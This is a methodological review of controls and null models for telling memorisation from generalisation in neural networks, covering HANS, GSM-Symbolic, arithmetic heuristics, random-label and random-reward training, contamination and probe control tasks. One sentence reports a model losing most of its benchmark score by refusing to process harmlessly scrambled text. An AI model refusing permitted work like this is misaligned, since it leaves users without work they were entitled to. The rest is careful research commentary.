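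That freedom removes the contrast in the coin example. Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to having already seen ten heads and three tails, which puts heads at 77%. After three heads and a tail, it predicts heads with probability (3 + 10) / (4 + 13) = 0.765. The memorising predictor with two stored coins gives the same probability, although this model can represent a coin of any bias. Longer prompts would distinguish it from a model with only those two coins, but not necessarily from one with hundreds of stored coins.

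One response is to make memorisation infeasible. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers on secret codes that pair each of 20 symbols with a different symbol, using a new code for every sequence. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, and training used 100,000 of them. On held-out codes, the network's predictions for symbols it had not yet seen decoded differed from the exact answer by a total variation distance of 0.027. This rules out a stored list of codes. However, the exact answer is an even split among the symbols not yet used, so a program that crosses off used symbols would also get it right. The method also needs control over training, which researchers don't have for a finished language model.

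For models that are already trained, researchers can change the examples in the prompt instead. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates recognising a familiar task, which a model can do even when the example labels are wrong, from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels. Models from three families had some success by recognition alone, but only their learning of new pairings improved with model size and more examples. The examples can therefore do more than identify a familiar task, but without exact predictors these results can't show what procedure the models used.

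Memorising and generalising may also not be the only options for these models. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, report counterexamples both to the idea that a model only selects a training task and to the idea that it applies a general learning algorithm. Their text classification experiments instead support the idea that the model composes several training tasks to perform a new one. The memorising predictor averages over stored tasks but never composes them, so a model that does compose them could beat it on new tasks and still depend on stored tasks.

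## Could a collection of narrow rules give the same answers?

A network can do well on new cases without storing answers or learning the general rule, if a few narrow rules give the right answer on most of the test. For example, the rule "if every word of the second sentence appears in the first, the second follows" applies to sentences nobody has written before, so keeping test items out of training doesn't rule out the possibility that the network is using it.

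### Items on which the two rules disagree

To check for a suspected heuristic, researchers write it as a program and run it on the same test as the network. If the program scores far below the network, the heuristic can't explain the network's whole score. If the program scores about as well, they find or build items where the heuristic and the intended rule give different answers, and score the network on those alone.

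Suppose that a test has 100 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first:

| Correct answer | All words of the second sentence are in the first (heuristic: follows) | Some are not (heuristic: does not follow) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | 45 pairs, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer" | 5 pairs, such as "The judge danced" and "Someone danced" |
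| Does not follow | 5 pairs, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 45 pairs, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The artist slept" |

A network that uses the heuristic scores 90%, and so does one that compares meanings but gets one pair in ten wrong. On the ten pairs where the heuristic and the rule disagree, the first network gets none right and the second gets about nine. A network that guessed would get about five, so a score well below that is evidence that the network is using the heuristic rather than guessing.

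The other pairs still matter as a control. A network that always answered "does not follow" would get every pair in the lower left cell right, and only its errors in the upper left cell would show that it gave the same answer every time.

### Word overlap in natural language inference

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known test with this design, for models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. HANS targets the word-overlap heuristic and two narrower versions of it. A model using the first narrower version treats any unbroken stretch of the first sentence as following from that sentence, and a model using the second does the same for any complete clause or phrase. HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates, all of which belong in the left-hand column of the table above. The heuristics give the right answer for half of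 them.

BERT, the strongest of the four models tested, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, all four models nearly always answered "follows", so they were almost always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer but mostly scored below 10% when they didn't. BERT recognised in 49% of cases that sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" don't mean the doctor resigned, but it never got a pair right when the second sentence swapped subject and object.

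People could judge most of the sentences correctly. Linguists who had not seen HANS before got 97% right, and online crowdworkers got 76%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%), so their mistakes did not come from the heuristics.

HANS doesn't show that word overlap explains BERT's 84% accuracy on MNLI. By McCoy and colleagues' count, the strict heuristic applies to only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.6%) and is right on 89% of those. BERT must have used something else for most of the test, perhaps including a looser rule that more overlap makes "follows" more likely. The scarcity of these pairs also helps explain why BERT failed on HANS. Only 261 training pairs contradicted the heuristic, and about half of those contained a "not", so BERT could have handled them with a second heuristic based on that word.

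McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and every model except one that can't use word order did very well on HANS. Since the models might have memorised the templates, the researchers also retrained them with some templates left out. BERT did well on some of the missing types, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But when they left out the pairs in which a passive sentence implies its active form, BERT got none of those pairs right. It had still trained on many passive sentences with the answer "does not follow", and had probably replaced one narrow rule with another.

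### Changing the names and numbers in a known problem

Researchers rarely know which heuristic to write down for a large language model, but they can alter a problem in ways that leave the intended method unchanged and check whether the model still solves it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the originals than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. They concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from training rather than reasoning formally.

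A table of stored answers would fail this test because the numbers are new, but a program that recognised each of the 100 templates and filled in the numbers would get all 5,000 variants right. A steady score is therefore evidence against stored answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem.

A drop is ambiguous too, because it may be noise. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argued for basic statistical analysis of such results. For one model, the best and worst of the 50 sets of variants differed by about 15 points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took such variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. But each set has only 100 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points on each set. Among 50 sets, the best and worst should then differ by about 18 points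 through chance alone. The expected spread is smaller if the model always solves some templates and never solves others.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the 2024 paper reported, and after accounting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation the researchers found was patterns learned from training data.

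A drop that isn't significant for one model may still be real, and drops in 21 of 25 models look like more than noise. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to have easy numbers, every model would appear to decline. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) avoids the problem of larger numbers by changing only the wording. Smaller models' scores still fell by 9–11%, and stronger models' scores fell by less.

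Models tested in 2026 lose little accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of original and variant problems. It scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 it solved only the variant. If the pairs were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time, but they come from only 100 templates, so the evidence for a real drop is weaker than that. The variants have been public since 2024, so a recent model may also have trained on them.

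*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found drops of about 0.5 to 3.5 points on GSM-Symbolic for models up to GPT-5.1. The drops grew when the researchers also rewrote the story but kept the calculation the same, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort lost 1.3 points from new names and numbers, and 7.6 points when the story changed as well. Part of the larger drop comes from how the researchers chose the items. They ran three other models on each rewritten problem and kept it automatically if the models disagreed, but applied a further filter if all three were right or all three were wrong. This favours problems that models find difficult. People checked every item to remove faulty problems, but this doesn't correct the bias towards difficult ones.

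### Adding a clause that should make no difference

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding an irrelevant remark to word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. This is a proper disagreement item because a program that turns every number in the text into an operation would answer 185, while a solver who understood the story would answer 190. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for the worst affected and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o.

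A solver might also sensibly subtract the small kiwis because people usually mention only facts that bear on their question. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the original items, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, which reproduced the large drop. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a solver might reasonably take into account, such as a remark that some of a player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers. On the 117 items that remained, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

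The large drops on the unaudited items are therefore poor evidence of pattern matching. But the 117 audited items are too few to rule out a drop of 3 or 4 points, and the language model GPT-5.5 chose them. If the same clauses confuse both GPT-5.5 and the models under test, removing items with those clauses will hide real failures. Opus, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the items, whereas GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The drops were still not significant, so the result doesn't depend on one auditor's cut-off.

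The clause also makes the problem longer and adds a number. A fair control would therefore add filler of the same length with as many digits. If a model fails equally often with the filler, it has trouble with extra material in general, and its failures aren't evidence of how it treats the meaning of the clause.

Problems with no answer are another kind of disagreement item, because a program that always converts text into sums will still return a number. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, using the same 100 original problems. Adding irrelevant context made GPT-4o-mini fail, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it well. All four did badly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer without pointing out the impossibility. They reliably objected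 when essential information was missing, so they were not applying operations to whatever numbers they found. They may also have noticed the impossible premise and answered anyway, because users generally want an answer.

Some tests disguise the text without changing the problem. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, and told the models how to undo each one. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by up to 54% for open models. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. The small losses show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't depend on familiar wording in the prompt. They could still be recalling memorised answers, because once they unscramble a problem from 2024 or 2025, they have its original text.

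### The rules inside a network that does arithmetic

All these tests infer a network's method from its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues instead looked for the rules inside four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in one step, without written working. Llama3-8B represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

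To find which parts of the model matter, the researchers first replaced one part's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each of the four operations.

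They then recorded how strongly each of these 3,200 neurons responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the score of every number in that range. Others responded to features of one number in the pair, such as whether it was even. To classify the neurons, the researchers listed such patterns and compared the problems each pattern covers with those that activated each neuron most. They counted a neuron as an instance of a pattern if the overlap exceeded 0.6, which classified 91% of the neurons.

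A pattern found this way might play no part in the calculation, so Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems that fitted the pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29%, from 95%. On other problems, it generally fell less. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons chosen separately for each problem, using only the patterns that the problem fitted. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from patterns that the problem did not fit. The neurons from patterns that did not fit serve as the null model, and the comparison shows that the damage was not just due to the number of neurons switched off.

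Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and regard it as neither memorisation nor an algorithm. A neuron for answers from 150 to 180 covers about 26,000 different subtractions, so the mechanism isn't memorisation of individual problems. They don't consider it an algorithm because it makes mistakes and has no sequence of steps like column addition. Instead, many independent rules each add a little support to the right answer. The mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules, since problems the model got wrong fitted more of its neurons' patterns than problems it got right. However, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

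The researchers chose the patterns, so a more systematic scheme could be hidden among them. They also note that column addition needs separate digits, which these models don't receive when a number is a single token. A model that writes out its working or runs a program may use a different method from one that has to answer immediately.

### More orderly accounts of addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues for a more systematic mechanism, in which a model represents numbers partly as angles, like positions on a clock face, and adds numbers by adding their angles. Nikankin and colleagues had already considered a related proposal based on periodic features of numbers, and thought it described only part of the mechanism.

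*The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied sums of several numbers and found activations arranged around the ten possible digits of the answer. It describes the activations using the column total and the carry, the same quantities used in the school method. This fit is weaker evidence than Nikankin and colleagues' experiments because it doesn't by itself show that the model calculates with those quantities.

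*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) instead specified a heuristic and derived where it should fail. A language model writes the answer from left to right, although carries move from right to left. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether the tens column carries. The proposed heuristic looks only one column ahead, where 4 + 5 = 9 carries only if the units column does, so it can't reliably give the first digit.

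With two numbers and random digits, one column in ten is ambiguous like this. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so a column is ambiguous if its total ends in 8 or 9, which happens in two columns out of ten. With four numbers, three columns in ten are ambiguous. The heuristic therefore predicts that models will get worse as the sum gets more terms, and the paper uses it to explain the decline it measured.

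### When a set of rules is the algorithm

An unordered collection of narrow rules can give exact answers. Suppose a network has 31 neurons, one for each possible remainder when the answer is divided by 7, 11 or 13, and each neuron raises the score of every possible answer with that remainder. For 226 − 68, the neurons for remainders 4, 4 and 2 respond, and 158 is the only number from 0 to 1,000 that has all three, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. The network can find each remainder from the remainders of 226 and 68, without first computing the answer. Engineers use this method, called a residue number system, in some computer hardware.

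Nikankin and colleagues' procedure would class each of these neurons as a heuristic. Switching one off would reduce accuracy more on problems that fit its pattern than on others, as it generally did in Llama3-8B. Their experiments show that the model uses many partial rules, but can't show on their own that the rules don't together form an algorithm. The model's errors are stronger evidence for that, as is the finding that some neurons didn't respond to problems that fit their pattern. Even this evidence isn't decisive, because a network could also carry out an exact method unreliably.

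If a claim is only about behaviour, a set of rules that gives the right answer to every possible input is as good as the algorithm. The difference matters when inputs go beyond those in training, and one way to detect it is to count the new parts needed for a wider range. If each neuron covers 30 consecutive answers, the number of neurons would have to grow from about 34 to more than 33,000 to cover answers up to a million. The remainder method would need only 59 more, for the primes 17, 19 and 23. Column addition would need no new rules, because it applies the same ones to each extra digit.

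Testing a network on longer numbers is easier than counting its parts, but a failure is hard to interpret. A network that has learned column addition may have too few layers to pass the carry along, or may not have been trained on the tokens for larger numbers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites more informative failures. Models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when the digits were replaced with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. The order of the numbers doesn't change their sum, so giving two different answers is evidence that a model hasn't learned a general method, even when the numbers are short.

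Researchers can also check where the errors occur. An unreliable adder should make mistakes in all sorts of columns, whereas a network that looks one column ahead should make them mainly where the next column is ambiguous. Comparing the two on sums of the same length keeps the difficulty of long numbers from affecting the result.

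## What does training on shuffled labels or random rewards show?

Researchers can use a network as its own null model by retraining it after destroying the connection it was meant to learn. With labelled data, they shuffle the labels or replace them with random ones. This can show whether the network can memorise its training set and whether its score on the real labels could be luck. When a model learns from rewards instead, the equivalent control is to assign each reward at random.

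### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks again with a random label on every training photograph.

| Network | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
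|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain three-layer network | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Guessing gets 10%, so the networks had stored the random labels and learned nothing that helped with new photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. A network can therefore store false labels while also learning the pattern in the true ones.

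These results ruled out a popular explanation of why networks do well on new cases, which was that they are too limited to memorise. Statistical learning theory measures this limit as capacity, meaning how well a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. For labels of +1 and −1, one measure of capacity is the Rademacher complexity,

R = the average, over random labellings, of the highest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) that any model in the class reaches,

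where σᵢ is the random label of example i and h(xᵢ) is the model's answer. Each match adds 1 to the sum and each mismatch subtracts 1. If the best model typically matches 75% of the random labels, R is 0.5, and if it matches all of them, R is 1. The theory guarantees similar training and test errors when R is small. At R = 1 it guarantees nothing.

The usual techniques for discouraging memorisation didn't explain the good test scores either. Removing two of them, random cropping and weight decay, lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

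The experiment also rules out a narrower version of the old explanation, in which training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If training were limited in this way, the theory would predict similar errors on training and test data. Random labels force a high test error, so the training error should also have been high, but it was close to zero.

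The experiment did not refute the theory, but the theory's theorems don't apply to these networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems guarantee good generalisation for simple classes of models and do not imply that complex classes must fail. Many researchers now propose that, among all the models that fit the training data perfectly, training favours the simplest. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no known theorem connects an individual model's simplicity with success on new data, and that how simple a model looks depends on the language used to describe it.

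Because networks can fit random labels perfectly, perfect training accuracy is no evidence that a network learned abstract structure. But as with storage capacity, the ability to memorise answers doesn't show that a network memorised them when there was a rule to learn.

### Could the score be luck?

Zhang and colleagues adapted their experiment from a family of statistical tests that includes the permutation test. A permutation test asks how often a score this high would arise if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, repeats the whole analysis each time, and calculates

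p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a network learns to tell scans of ill people from scans of healthy people, with one scan per person, and gets 62% right on held-out scans. The researcher shuffles the labels 999 times, and 14 of the shuffled runs score 62% or more. The p-value is then (1 + 14) / (999 + 1) = 0.015.

The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. If the labels are meaningless, the real score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 1.5% chance of being in the top 15. Without the added 1s, p would be 0 whenever all the shuffled runs scored lower than the real one, and no finite number of shuffles can justify a p-value of 0.

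Each shuffled run has to repeat every choice the researcher made. If the 62% came from the best of 12 network layers, each shuffled run must also report its best layer. A low p doesn't show what the network learned. If the ill people were all scanned at one hospital, a network that recognised the hospital's scanner would pass the test.

The shuffle must also keep related items together. Suppose the 1,000 scans come from 20 patients, with 50 scans per patient, and 10 of the patients are ill. The researcher puts a random half of the scans in the training set. A network that only recognises individual patients will get almost every test scan right. If the researcher shuffles the labels scan by scan, two scans of the same patient can have different labels, so recognising the patient no longer helps. The shuffled scores drop to about 50%, p is tiny, and the network appears to have learned the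 disease. If the researcher shuffles patient by patient, all 50 scans of a patient still share a label. The shuffled scores are then about as high as the real one, so the real score is not evidence that the network learned the disease.

Testing on new patients removes this shortcut, but the grouping still matters. If the network gives the same answer for all 50 scans of a patient, a test on 10 new patients effectively has only 10 items. A score of 70% on 500 independent scans would be about nine standard errors above chance, but tossing a coin for each of the 10 patients would get at least seven right 17% of the time. The same applies to paragraphs from one document or moves from one game.

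### Rewarding a model at random

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for that problem) / standard deviation of those rewards.

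Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a coin toss decides each reward, correct and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so accuracy should not improve.

One model improved a great deal after training in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

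| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

A new training method that adds 20 points to this model's score has therefore done no better than random rewards. But the difference between the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards and the 21.4-point gain from random ones doesn't measure how much the correct rewards taught the model, because the two runs may have improved in different ways. With random rewards, the share of answers containing Python code rose from 65% to 95.6%. With correct rewards, it rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

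With random rewards, the scores of the Llama and OLMo models in the study mostly stayed about the same or fell. Even for Qwen, the benefit nearly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than the correct one changed its score on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Had the model seen the problems?

The contrast between old and new problems suggests contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so a general ability to guess how mathematics problems continue doesn't explain its MATH-500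 results. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by making the model recall memorised answers.

To test that, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a benchmark that a model can't have memorised. A program generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It makes 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 operations. The answers often have long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. Wu and colleagues instead gave a reply a, when the correct answer was b, the reward

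r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. A reply of 200.4 when the answer is 200 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.799.

Qwen was trained on 700 problems with 5 operations and, separately, on 700 problems with 10 operations, then tested on 300 other problems of each length. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the shorter problems and no meaningful gain on the longer ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

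Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500, because random rewards didn't help on RandomCalculation even though Qwen is evidently good at arithmetic. But RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in having no word problems and in using long decimals, which make the model's token predictions much less certain. Either difference might explain why random rewards failed there, even if contamination had no part in the gains on MATH-500.

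### Old habits and the training algorithm

A different explanation is that random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO uses clipping, which ignores further upward pushes on a token once its probability has risen by 20% in an update, and further downward pushes once it has fallen by 20%. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only limit how far it falls. A token at 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restricts it in both directions. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier.

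One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code, which it could not run. Before training, it got 60.9% of problems right when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably increased either code-writing or accuracy. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO favours choices that are already likely even in a toy problem without language, while two simpler algorithms left performance roughly unchanged.

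*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping made the model more certain of its answers, but greater certainty did not reliably improve accuracy.

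Some of the gain may not require training. Making Qwen start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was much too low, often because of the prompt, the sampling settings or the way the researchers extracted answers. Training that only teaches a model the answer format will then appear to have improved its reasoning. A fair control therefore includes the starting model with its best ordinary prompt.

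### Are stronger models better at using random rewards?

Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is how often the model is already right. Suppose that it writes G answers to a problem and n of them are correct. They measure the damage from random rewards as the credit that correct answers lose compared with error-free rewards, which averages

n(G − n) / G.

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The damage also varies less between updates with 14 correct, which fits the paper's finding that stronger models have smoother training curves.

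However, n(G − n)/G is also the credit that correct answers get from error-free rewards. On average, random rewards cancel all of it, no matter how strong the model is. The formula can explain why a strong model is disrupted less, but not why it improves.

Their experiments provide better support. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and possibly contaminated, gained little. Contamination alone is therefore not enough to produce the gains. It may still contribute, because Chen and colleagues report that both the improved Llama's base model and its teacher showed contamination on MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* also finds that results of this kind depend on how well the model could already do the task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

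### Looking for the stored answers inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for a memorisation mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained with incorrect rewards, it became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. The researchers then selected problems that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards. They traced the change mainly to layers 18–20, which appear to trigger recall, and to later layers that adapt to the new signal.

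To check this, the researchers restored the original weights in part of layers 18–20. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. The original model scored 78% on the same problems in this test, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. But the researchers had selected these problems because the original model got them wrong. Its 78% score suggests that it could often solve many of them and had missed them on one attempt, so they are poor examples of problems the model could solve only after training.

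Yan and colleagues chose MinervaMath as their second contaminated benchmark because its scores changed so much after training with spurious rewards. Its contamination is also doubtful, because Qwen had completed only 0.37% of its problems in Wu and colleagues' partial-prompt test, against 0% for Llama.

Yan and colleagues also built a detector that weakens 50 neurons in layer 19 when a prompt seems to trigger recall. It acted on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had newly solved, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. This is good evidence that some of the gains depend on those neurons. Scores on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 did not change, because the detector never acted on those benchmarks.

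A smaller Qwen model showed a similar pattern. The researchers compared two kinds of component in that model, using a permutation test that randomly reverses the sign of each paired difference. They report p = 0.000699965, or 14/20,001, which is what the formula above gives if 13 of 20,000 shuffles did at least as well as the real data.

### Random rewards as a test of ability

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the random-reward control to measure what a model already contains. They prove that coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so training would proceed in exactly the same way with a different answer key. Any improvement must therefore come from the prompts and what was already in the model. A probe trained on correct labels doesn't support the same conclusion, because it may learn the task from the labels.

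They applied the method to saved copies of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic word problems.

| Copy of the model | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly after a switch to more specialised data | not given here | 26.8 points |

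Correct rewards also worked for the third copy. Mao and colleagues call the three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). Contamination can't easily explain the last stage, because the problems were new.

The same team then tested whether the quality of the answers explains the gains, as Chen and colleagues' account implies. They trained the second and third copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the third copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the second copy gained 2.9. When the second copy had written them, the third gained 4.5 and the second gained 0.6. Since both copies trained on the same answers and rewards each time, the difference between their gains must come from the models themselves.

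Another experiment replaced every question with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training prompts contained no problems to solve, so in the successful runs the model probably learned to use a way of answering that it already had.

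The method is still a very noisy measure. The 26.8-point average gain comes from eight runs, and the four that reached 59% or more produced most of it. Across twelve copies from the later phase of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. The best run is also a misleading summary, because choosing it requires the correct answers, and the proof covers only procedures that never use them. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may just learn to produce correct responses more reliably, which would not by itself show consistent knowledge.

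The cause of the original gains is still disputed. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes them to clipping, which the 2025 version had offered only as a hypothesis. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call the question open because the competing experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report random-reward and format-reward baselines, test more than one family of models, and use benchmarks published after the models' training data ended.

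## When a probe reads a concept from a network, what is the fair comparison?

To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through a network without changing its weights, record the activations at one layer, and fit the probe to predict the labels from those activations. They then score it on held-out examples. A common test is part-of-speech tagging, where each word gets a label such as noun or verb. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a probe that labels both correctly seems to show that the network computes each word's role from the rest of the sentence.

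A probe can also score well when the network has not learned the concept. The probe has its own weights, so it may memorise the usual label of each word. The input words may also carry the answer before the network processes them. For example, a list of the words that often appear near "kitchen" is enough to identify it as a noun. These two possibilities need different null models.

### Control tasks

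Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "love" might be a determiner in every sentence. Each label was about as common in the random labelling as in the real one. They drew the labels after the network was trained, so the network can't have learned them, and a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and storing its label.

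Each word has to keep the same random label every time it occurs. Otherwise, memorising a word's label would not help on held-out sentences, and even a good memoriser would score near chance.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 possible labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. The other two probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

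| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real labels but 21.6 points higher at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removed more than half of that extra memorisation and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

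Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity reversed their order. Linear probes scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, and several studies had found the same ordering. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and then use the label it has memorised for that word. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore come from easier memorisation rather than a better representation of grammar.

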